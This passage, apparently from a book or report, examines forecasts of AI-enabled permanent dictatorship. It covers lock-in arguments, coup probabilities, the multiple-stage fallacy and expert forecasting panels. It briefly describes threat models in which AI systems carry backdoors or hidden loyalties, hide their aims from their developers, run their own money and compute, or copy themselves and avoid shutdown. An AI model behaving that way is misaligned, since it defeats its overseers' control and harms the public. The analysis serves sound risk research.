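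### Whether AI could cut the risk thirtyfold

The fullest version of that argument is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the best extended discussion of lock-in. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do, would make it technically feasible to write down a complicated set of goals, store it without change, and build institutions that competently pursue it for millions of years or longer. They do not claim that anyone will probably do this, and such an institution would need enough power at the start to defend itself.

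Software can preserve a goal unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the text exactly. With AI, a regime could also copy its officials, by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal system and repeatedly replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

Second, the regime could correct errors. Suppose it keeps three copies of its goals, each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and once a year the regime restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The system fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Compared with a single copy, three copies reduce the risk by a factor of more than thirty, and five would reduce it about a thousandfold. But this works only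 if the errors are independent. If the designers made a mistake in the original, or someone hid a back door in it, every copy has the same flaw and comparing them won't reveal it.

The third part is enforcement. If AI systems replaced a dictator's soldiers, police and administrators and obeyed him completely, a general strike or a mutiny would no longer be much of a threat. A regime might also try to change what people want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advances in neuroscience could let believers make their own convictions, or their children's, much harder to give up.

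Even if all three parts work, some danger remains. The total hazard is roughly the sum of the separate ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that foreign defeat contributes 0.8% a year, rebellion 0.7% and a failed succession 0.5%. If AI eliminated rebellion and succession problems, the hazard would still be 0.8%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 1 in 3,000. To bring the total down to 0.07%, AI would have to deal with foreign rivals as well. World rule would therefore help a regime last as well as extend its reach, because no foreign rival would be left to defeat it. A regime that controls only one country would need nuclear weapons, a defensive advantage or reliable treaties to get the same protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that countries could build AI systems that enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides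 came to regret it.

Evidence about real AI in real autocracies is much more modest. In the best-known study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues combined data on unrest across China with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition, weather that normally favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers.

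Because the police can't control the weather, the weather comparison helps separate the effect of the cameras from the reasons for buying them. But places that buy many cameras may also differ in other ways, such as hiring more police. Fewer local protests also don't necessarily make the government less likely to fall. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before it had this technology. The study supports the claim that AI helps autocrats control unrest, but it doesn't estimate how much longer they will last, and it provides no evidence for a factor of thirty.

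### How AI could make dictators less secure

Replacing soldiers with software protects a dictator from mutiny, but it could also make him easier to overthrow. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade many officers to join him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that in an automated army he might need only a back door, a few hidden instructions or a successful cyberattack. A foreign enemy could use the same methods to take control of the weapons instead of merely disabling them.

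A coup of this kind might only replace one dictator with another. It would end the first man's rule and perhaps his ideology, but his subjects would be no freer. So AI could shorten individual dictators' rule while making dictatorship itself last longer. A forecaster has to decide whether she is estimating how soon a dictator will fall or how soon dictatorship will end, and the same problem affects Kemp's dynasties.

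Dictators also get poor information because people are afraid to tell them the truth. AI surveillance could reveal what citizens do and say in private. But software trained on what frightened people write in public will misrepresent what they think, and officials who fear the dictator have reasons to adjust the results before he sees them.

The legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI systems able to act on their own, and in some cases to manage their own money and computing power, are becoming a source of power that no state can hold to account. He says authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies, just as even the most autocratic government can't stop pollution from blowing across its borders. Veitch offers analogies and legal reasoning, but no cases of an autocracy losing control. His argument also suits governments that depend on courts better than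 it suits dictatorships. A dictator who distrusts an AI system can have the data centre switched off without asking whether anyone broke the law. This gets harder once his army, tax office and police all run on the system, and by then he may not be able to tell whether it still obeys him.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems for policing, warfare, welfare and transport in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies shared many features that help authoritarian practices, including police use of administrative data and human checks that operators could skip, though they had expected significant differences between types of regime. As of 2022, a Moscow system for paying metro fares by facial recognition had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests.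 In Xinjiang, the authorities collected enormous amounts of data on Uyghurs but used fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain, so serious repression did not require very advanced AI.

Officials formally scrapped only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud software, after audits found bias. This single case is weak evidence that open institutions can reverse a bad decision. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fell into worrying categories and deferred studying features that might restrain abuse, so their comparison can't show whether AI strengthens autocracy on balance. It is more useful for understanding how a tyranny could begin. A democracy might build the tools for its own reasons, and a later government could inherit them.

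On the present evidence, AI probably helps established autocrats against protesters, though nobody knows how it affects their total risk of losing power. Cutting that risk thirtyfold is possible in principle, but it would need AI systems that for centuries stay loyal, cannot be stolen and can keep foreign enemies out. A careful sceptic could say that they know of no historical case that tests this combination, but that this is no reason to put the probability at zero.

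### Why a small chance of entry matters more without an exit

If people can always overthrow a tyranny eventually, rare tyrannies take up little of history. Suppose a world tyranny has a 1% chance of beginning in each century of freedom. If its yearly risk of collapse is 2%, it lasts 50 years on average, and humanity spends roughly 0.5% of its time under tyranny. If the yearly risk is only 0.07%, the average rises to about 1,400 years and the share to about an eighth. If tyrannies never collapse, the share eventually approaches 100%, even though the chance of one beginning is the same.

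If a permanent tyranny has a 1% chance of beginning each century, the chance of avoiding one for *k* centuries is 0.99^*k*, which falls to one half after about 69 centuries. For most of that time, permanent tyranny would look like something that never happens, and people could point to thousands of years of safety, as they can now. But the probability that one has begun would keep rising toward certainty, because it only has to begin once.

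This argument assumes that the risk stays at 1% per century. If it started at 1% and halved every century because people built better defences, the total chance of falling into permanent tyranny would be only about 2%. The argument also assumes that no other outcome is permanent. Humanity might go extinct first, or might find a way to make world tyranny impossible for good. If each century brought a 4% chance of such lasting protection and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, the chance of ending in tyranny would be about one in five, however long the future lasted.

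## Multiplying the steps that lead to a permanent dictatorship

A forecaster who has no past cases to count can divide the event into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers. The product is a factored estimate. It follows the same rule as the late train and the missed flight, with more steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

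The rule is always correct. Factored estimates go wrong because forecasters choose the wrong steps or give them the wrong probabilities, and both mistakes are easy to make.

### Two calculations by the same author

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism, has published two calculations of the risk. Each has three steps.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
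| Step 1 | 10%: someone invents an AI system that gives whoever controls it a decisive edge over rivals | 25%: future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible |
| Step 2 | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule |
| Step 3 | 1%: the state manages to use AI to entrench its rule perpetually | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule |
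| Product | 0.003% | 0.31% |

Clare rounded the first product to 1 in 30,000, and 80,000 Hours now gives the second as 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. The result rose about a hundredfold because the three numbers rose by factors of 2.5, 8.3 and 5, which multiply to 104.

The revision also changed the steps. A decisive advantage over rivals is now the last step instead of the first, and the ruler no longer has to lead a totalitarian state. Readers of the first version had asked whether the regime would need a decisive advantage from the outset, whether it could begin as a democracy or even a company, and what justified the 1%. The current version allows for a ruler who starts out in a democracy or a company, but it still requires a decisive advantage. 80,000 Hours doesn't say which feedback led to the revision.

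The first version also had no end date, while the current one covers roughly the next century. A shorter window can only lower a probability, so Clare's view of the danger may have changed by even more than a hundredfold.

Readers who know only the verbal summaries would hardly notice any of this. In August 2024 Clare told 80,000 Hours subscribers that the chance was "much less than 1%", and the current article puts it below 1%. The number 0.3% also appeared in the first version, but as the product of the first two steps, which was the chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power, whether or not it lasted.

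80,000 Hours acknowledges that the current figures are rough and invites readers to put in their own. Sets of numbers that aren't obviously unreasonable can give results that differ by a factor of 500. Multiplying 50%, 50% and 20% gives 5%, while multiplying 10%, 10% and 1% gives 0.01%.

### Davidson's estimate for the United States

An AI-enabled coup in the United States is a much narrower event. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute and co-author of a report on AI-enabled coups, put its chance at about 10% in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He called the number "very made up" and said it was roughly the same as his probability of a takeover by AI itself.

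Davidson explained the 10% by starting with the conditions he considers fairly likely. A very small number of companies will probably develop the most powerful AI, and either their executives or the government will have great control over how people use it, with few effective checks. He is less sure that somebody in that position would do something egregious before the rest of society put safeguards in place, or that the attempt would work. He suggested about 40% for each of these two steps.

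Multiplying two steps of 40% each gives 16%. To bring that down to 10%, the conditions Davidson considers fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 63%. That is a reasonable reading of "fairly likely", although he did not do this calculation himself.

As he talked, he began to think 10% might be too low, because there are two routes to a permanent dictatorship and perhaps he should add their probabilities. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey only him. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep hidden control of systems the state had come to depend on. Two routes with a 10% chance each would give a total of 19% if they were independent, 20% if they could never both happen, and 10% only if they always succeeded or failed together.

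In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the risk for the United States is about 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends without AI. On those figures, AI accounts for about four fifths of the risk.

When asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number. A constant yearly risk that added up to 10% over 30 years would come to about 1.7% over five, but his reasoning doesn't fit a constant risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would see no five-year risk if AI could not automate AI research and so improve very suddenly. The short-term danger therefore depends on whether and when that happens.

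All of these figures are for a successful coup in one country, not for a regime that then lasts for centuries.

### Routes that a single chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. 80,000 Hours describes four routes but does this for only one chain, which ends with a decisive advantage over rivals. That chain leaves out the possibility that a government entrenches itself in one large country without such an advantage, a case close to the partial control that worries Althaus. If this route had a 1% chance and rarely overlapped with the others, including it would raise the total from 0.3% to about 1.3%.

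For two routes, the correct sum is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Adding routes can also produce numbers that are far too high. The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an event look improbable by listing many necessary steps and slightly underestimating each one. The reverse trick is to list many sufficient routes and slightly overestimate each. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the combined chance is under 10%. Few people will object to 5% for a route that sounds plausible, and an imaginative forecaster can always add more routes.

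If every route to a permanent dictatorship requires technology that makes entrenchment possible, and the chance of that technology is 25%, then the combined probability of all the routes cannot exceed 25%, however many there are. It is therefore safer to estimate the probability of this shared condition once, then estimate the probabilities of the routes assuming it holds.

### Judging a step as if the earlier ones had happened

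Each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Forecasters often know this and still get it wrong, because they have to imagine a world in which events that surprised them have already happened. In the standard example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each. That comes to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

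Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks Silver probably judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump. In a passage that *The multiple stage fallacy* quotes, Yudkowsky argues that Silver should have asked what he would believe after watching Trump win every earlier stage. A candidate who has survived that long is probably stronger than Silver had thought, so the later stages should look easier. Yudkowsky adds that even people who understand this find it hard to change their minds enough in response to events they are only imagining.

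Clare's first calculation may have the same problem. By the last step, a totalitarian state already has a decisive edge over its rivals, so it would have little to fear from foreign enemies. A 1% chance of entrenchment seems low for a regime in that position, unless most of the doubt is about whether it would last "perpetually".

In the current version, the second step is the chance that someone tries to entrench their rule, given technology that makes it possible. People who want permanent power but see no way to get it don't try, so their behaviour today is a poor guide to what they would do with that technology. Those who do try have probably chosen a moment when they expect to win, which should raise the probability of the third step.

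Other connections between steps lower the estimate. Technology that alarms people may lead them to prepare, and an open attempt at permanent rule would give other countries a reason to unite. The ability to build AI with hidden loyalties could make a coup more feasible but also make its leaders less willing to attempt it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that a company able to build AI that hides its loyalty to the company from everyone else should worry that the AI is hiding its own aims from the company. Davidson replied that the company's own tests might give it good evidence against this, but he agreed that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate before spreading such systems widely.

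### Too many steps and too few

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of long chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". Besides poor conditioning, it involves a reluctance to give any step a very high probability. If an outcome requires five steps that are each 99% likely, its probability is about 95%. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% would put the outcome at 33% at most, or 11% at most if it required ten such steps.

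Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to giving each step too low a probability. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to the entry, that must have meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Either number might have sounded overconfident without a market price to support it. Anyone who refuses to use probabilities that high can make almost any event look improbable by adding steps.

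Clare's calculations are not a clear case of this. They have only three steps, and he hasn't given a nearly certain step a lower probability out of caution. Someone who thinks his answer is too low has to dispute particular numbers, and it makes more sense to question how each step's probability is conditioned on the earlier steps than to object to the number of steps.

A chain with too few steps has different problems. The last step in the current version combines gaining an advantage over rivals, suppressing opposition at home, solving the problem of succession and keeping the regime unchanged indefinitely. No single body of evidence covers all four, so it's hard to judge whether 5% is reasonable for the whole step. If the four were equally difficult, 5% overall would mean about 47% for each. A forecaster who gave each 80% would get 41% overall, and one who gave each 20% would get 0.16%.

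Combining steps can also make a story seem too likely. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts, which it can never be. Writing the parts out separately is a good defence against this, but Arbital notes that people who know about the fallacy may find a long chain even more persuasive. There is no correct number of steps, but it is sensible to divide a chain where the evidence changes, such as between the technical question of whether AI can preserve a ruler's goals and the political question of whether other countries would let him reach that point.

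### What the product of three best guesses hides

Even with the right steps, a single number for each one can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster has three factors and is very unsure about all of them. She thinks each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and that learning one would tell her nothing about the others. There are then eight equally likely combinations:

| How many factors are 50% | Combinations | Probability of the outcome |
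|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0001% |
| One | 3 | 0.005% |
| Two | 3 | 0.25% |
| All three | 1 | 12.5% |

The mean of the eight results is about 1.7%, which is also the cube of the average factor (0.255³ ≈ 0.017). But none of the eight results is close to 1.7%. Half of them are 0.005% or less, and the highest contributes about 94% of the mean.

Her credence in the outcome should still be 1.7%, as an example with coins shows. If a bag holds one coin with two heads and seven with two tails, a coin picked at random has a one-in-eight chance of landing heads. Those are the right odds for a bet, even though no single coin in the bag has that chance. The median, or middle result, would be the wrong number to bet on because it ignores how high the highest results are.

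The three factors could also move together, so that all are 1% or all are 50%, if they had a common cause such as how capable AI eventually becomes. Their product would then be either 0.0001% or 12.5%, with a mean of about 6.3%. A forecaster who multiplied the three averages, each 25.5%, would still get 1.7%, which is almost four times too low.

She can fix this by conditioning each probability on the earlier steps having happened. If the first step happens, she has strong evidence that the factors are all 50%, so she should raise the second from 25.5% to about 49%. After the second step, the third should be almost exactly 50%. The product of 25.5%, 49% and 50% is about 6.3%. This example illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint about Silver, which is that each success should change the forecaster's opinion of the next step.

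### The argument of "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, uses the gap between the mean and the typical result to argue that people overestimate the danger from AI. It concerns AI that escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. Its model treats deliberate misuse as a separate path, so its numbers do not estimate the risk of dictatorship, but the statistical argument would apply to both risks.

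The essay takes six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. They run from strong incentives to build and use advanced AI to an outcome bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. In the survey behind the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, and 14 of them called themselves full or marginal experts. Multiplying the average estimates gives 18.7%.

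The author then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which the essay gives as its best estimate of the risk. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, and very low numbers pull it down sharply. In the example with three independent factors, it is about 0.035%, compared with a mean of 1.7%.

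*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is right that a few low answers can dominate a long product, and that a later high answer can't compensate, because no step can multiply the result by more than 100%. But this doesn't justify replacing 18.7% with 1.6%. When a simulation draws each answer independently, the average of the products must equal the product of the averages, apart from chance variation and small adjustments to the data, so the simulation cannot lower the mean. The essay itself says that a simple average of the results would be perhaps around 15%. Most of the apparent fall in risk comes from using a different kind of average, which does not give fair betting odds. The essay acknowledges that readers could dispute whether this average gives fair odds.

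The simulations also have a problem because they combine answers from different people. One person might believe, for the same reason, that AI will be hard to align and hard to contain, while another believes neither. Sampling the two answers separately loses this correlation, and the essay itself describes its method as "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

The survey provides weak evidence that this matters. Respondents also estimated the whole risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying their average answers for the steps. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. If people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to the others, multiplying the averages would produce a lower figure than multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the results. But the averages alone can't rule out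 that respondents were inconsistent, or that dividing the question into steps pushed their answers down.

The claim that humanity more likely than not lives in a world with a risk below 3% also needs an extra assumption. The simulations combine people's opinions at random. A result that appears in half of them has an even chance of being true of the real world only if the spread of opinion among 42 volunteers is a good measure of how uncertain everyone should be. The author calls this assumption the weakest part of the argument.

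The essay's practical advice, to report the whole distribution and spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, is sounder. In the example with three independent factors, the forecaster's credence would fall from 1.7% to about 0.07% if research showed that one factor was 1%, and rise to about 3.3% if it showed that the factor was 50%. The 1.7% is the right number for a decision she has to make today, but she needs the spread to see how much that research could be worth. 80,000 Hours publishes a single figure for each step, so its readers would have to supply the uncertainty themselves to do the same calculation for permanent dictatorship.

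### Finding the disagreement and the step to change

A factored estimate is most useful when two people compare their numbers. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the self-described experts arrived at a much higher risk than the full group. They differed most over whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, a step the experts put at 75.9% and the full group at 57.0%. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap between their final estimates, so the two groups would learn more from discussing that step than from arguing about the total.

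Clare's first two steps imply about a 6% chance that, during the next century, technology makes entrenchment possible and somebody tries it. Davidson puts the chance of a successful AI-enabled coup in the United States alone at about 10% over 30 years. These are different events, because a coup leader might not want permanent rule or have the means to achieve it. But if most such leaders would have both the wish and the means, Davidson must think attempts are considerably more likely than Clare does. Their disagreement would then start with the chance of an attempt, before the question of how long a regime could last.

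The steps also help people decide where to intervene. Halving any one factor halves the product, whether it falls from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%, so people should work on the factor that is easiest to halve. Davidson suggested on AXRP that rival AI companies could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties, which would make a coup by company leaders less likely to succeed. He also wants broad agreement that military AI systems should answer to many people instead of one, which would make it harder for a head of state to seize power.

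Some measures reduce the risk on one route and increase it on the other. Bringing all advanced AI development into a single government project might restrain company executives, but it could give a president exclusive control of the technology. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could be safer than current arrangements, and that several regulated projects would probably be safer still. If each route starts with a 10% risk, a badly designed project that halves the company risk but doubles the presidential one would raise the total from 20% to 25%, ignoring any overlap.

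## Asking panels of experts and forecasters

Clare and Davidson each worked through their own steps to reach their own estimates. Another approach is to ask many people the same question and combine their answers. A panel shows how widely informed people disagree, and some individual mistakes may cancel out, but it can't supply evidence that its members lack. The closest available panel question is how many of the world's largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, which is still quite different from a question about permanent dictatorship.

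### The ten largest economies in 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey about the future of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how they recruited its 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

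The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists forecast how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) would class as authoritarian in its Democracy Index. At the time, the EIU classed China and Russia as authoritarian, but not the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy or Canada.

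With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that the number will be four or more, and a 5% chance that it will be five or more.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the Institute's 2025 version, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the 2025 version of that scenario, it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Both scenarios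 describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so a government in the rapid scenario could have access to extremely capable surveillance tools without having installed them.

Panelists who expected more authoritarian governments argued in their written explanations that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, and that most of the added possibilities would be less democratic. Forecasters who become less sure about the future in general will also tend to give more weight to high counts, because the count starts at two and can fall by at most two but rise by up to eight.

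Comparing these results doesn't show how much difference rapid AI progress would make. The first, two authoritarian governments, is the middle of the panel's expectations, and the second, a serious chance of four, is about the high end. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, whatever happens with AI, there is a 60% chance of two or fewer, a 15% chance of three and a 25% chance of four or more. Her median is two and her chance of four or more is 25%, so her forecast matches both published results even though she believes AI makes no difference. The written explanations suggest that many panelists do think it matters, but to know how much difference they expect, we would also need their chance of four or more under slow progress.

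The Institute's summary does make this comparison for a different danger, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Here rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve in the first years and by five in the later years. None of these figures covers a dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive.

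### From four autocracies to a permanent one

The 25% covers authoritarian governments in 2040 whether or not they last. A country that fell into the EIU's lowest class in 2039 and held free elections again in 2045 would still count. Linz and Stepan would probably not call most such governments totalitarian. The 25% therefore includes many bad but ordinary outcomes, of a kind from which countries have often recovered.

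The question also doesn't cover world rule. Four authoritarian governments could be four rivals, and on Caplan's figures the danger of a world tyranny is tiny as long as the number of independent countries doesn't fall. The result is more relevant to Althaus's worry that autocracies might end up with a share of the future. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it were one of the two new autocracies, his figure of 20 to 25% for the autocratic share would roughly double.

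The panelists were forecasting what happens if AI progress is rapid, so their estimates also include democracies that fail because of a war, a debt crisis or a popular demagogue rather than AI. Even a higher probability under rapid progress than under slow progress wouldn't show that AI was the cause. A tense rivalry between great powers, for example, might lead governments both to spend heavily on AI and to restrict civil liberties, without either causing the other.

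The choice of index also matters, because forecasters who agree about the politics could still give different numbers if they trust different indices. V-Dem already classes India as an electoral autocracy, so a panel using V-Dem's categories would start from three. The EIU's latest index, *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), is subtitled "Democracy stabilises after eight years of decline", while V-Dem found 44 countries becoming more autocratic.

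The LEAP result is best used as evidence about an early step in a factored estimate, the probability that a powerful democracy will have an authoritarian government around the time AI makes entrenchment possible. The estimate would still need separate probabilities for whether that government would try to make its rule permanent and whether it would succeed.

### How likely rapid progress is

The 25% applies only if progress is rapid, so its importance depends partly on how likely that is. If *r* is the probability of rapid progress and *q* is the chance of four or more authoritarian governments without it, then the overall chance is

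0.25*r* + *q*(1 − *r*).

Suppose *q* is 10%, an invented figure. The overall chance is then 13% if *r* is 20%, and 17.5% if *r* is 50%.

An early LEAP result is not an estimate of *r*, although it looks like one. The Institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for rapid progress. In 2025 the Institute reported the average answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objected to this, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, set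 out the objection at length. The Institute corrected its wording. Murphy, replying to Bouchard, defended the question itself, arguing that the Institute can score the answers.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that offering it as the lowest option might push everyone's answers up. Murphy replied that other panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The disagreement was therefore partly about what AI could already do in 2025.

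Later answers suggest that the typical expert considers rapid progress by 2030 unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, which makes the overall chance by then about 20%. The rapid scenario also includes physical tasks and has to occur nine years sooner, so an expert with these views should give it a probability well below 20%.

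There is good reason to think such experts are too cautious. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI system's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. GPT-5.2's score rests on only 15 problems, of which it solved five, but a second forecast also looks too low. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

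Experts and superforecasters have slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expert's expectation rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and the average superforecaster's by 0.39.

A panel whose forecast for a programming test was off by four years could be just as far off on the rapid scenario, so it is reasonable to set *r* well above the value its members' answers imply. These results alone do not make the scenario likely, because programming is one of the areas in which AI has improved fastest, and neither result concerns robots or cancer. The same experts' political forecasts might also be wrong in either direction. Experts who underestimate AI do not necessarily underestimate the danger to democracy, because AI might help the people who defend it.

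### The 2022 tournament and its question about extinction

LEAP grew out of earlier work on more extreme outcomes. From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and disease. They worked through four stages, alone and in teams, and the Institute offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

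Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the person who made it. The Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but it may encourage them to withhold unusual opinions.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Expertise may not fully explain it, since 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. When the Institute told superforecasters to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070,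 their extinction estimates more than quadrupled.

The tournament had questions about extinction and about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, but none about dystopia. This is probably because a forecasting question needs an outcome that judges can recognise, and deaths are easier to measure than a loss of freedom. Judges might argue for decades about whether a regime was totalitarian, and they could never confirm that it was permanent. The LEAP question avoids this problem by using a published index and a date, but as a result it measures something much less serious.

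*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Institute released in September 2025, checks some of the tournament's short-range forecasts that have since come due. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters seem to have been further off on at least one question about AI, the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024. They expected $35 million and the experts expected $65 million, while rough estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around $60 million.

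This doesn't mean the experts are right about extinction. Early checks also put cautious forecasters at a disadvantage, because a forecast that a milestone is ten years away can be proved wrong within months, while a forecast that it will come within ten years can't be proved wrong until the ten years are up.

The superforecasters' skills may also be more relevant to dictatorship than to whether an AI system will pursue the wrong goal. They made their reputations on geopolitical questions, which are much closer to whether generals will obey a president or rival states will form an alliance. A good panel on permanent dictatorship would need both groups, because AI researchers know more about whether software could replace the generals.

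### Why argument didn't bring the two sides together

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out what caused the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

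At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

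The two groups disagreed mostly about more distant events and how to reason. The median sceptic put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

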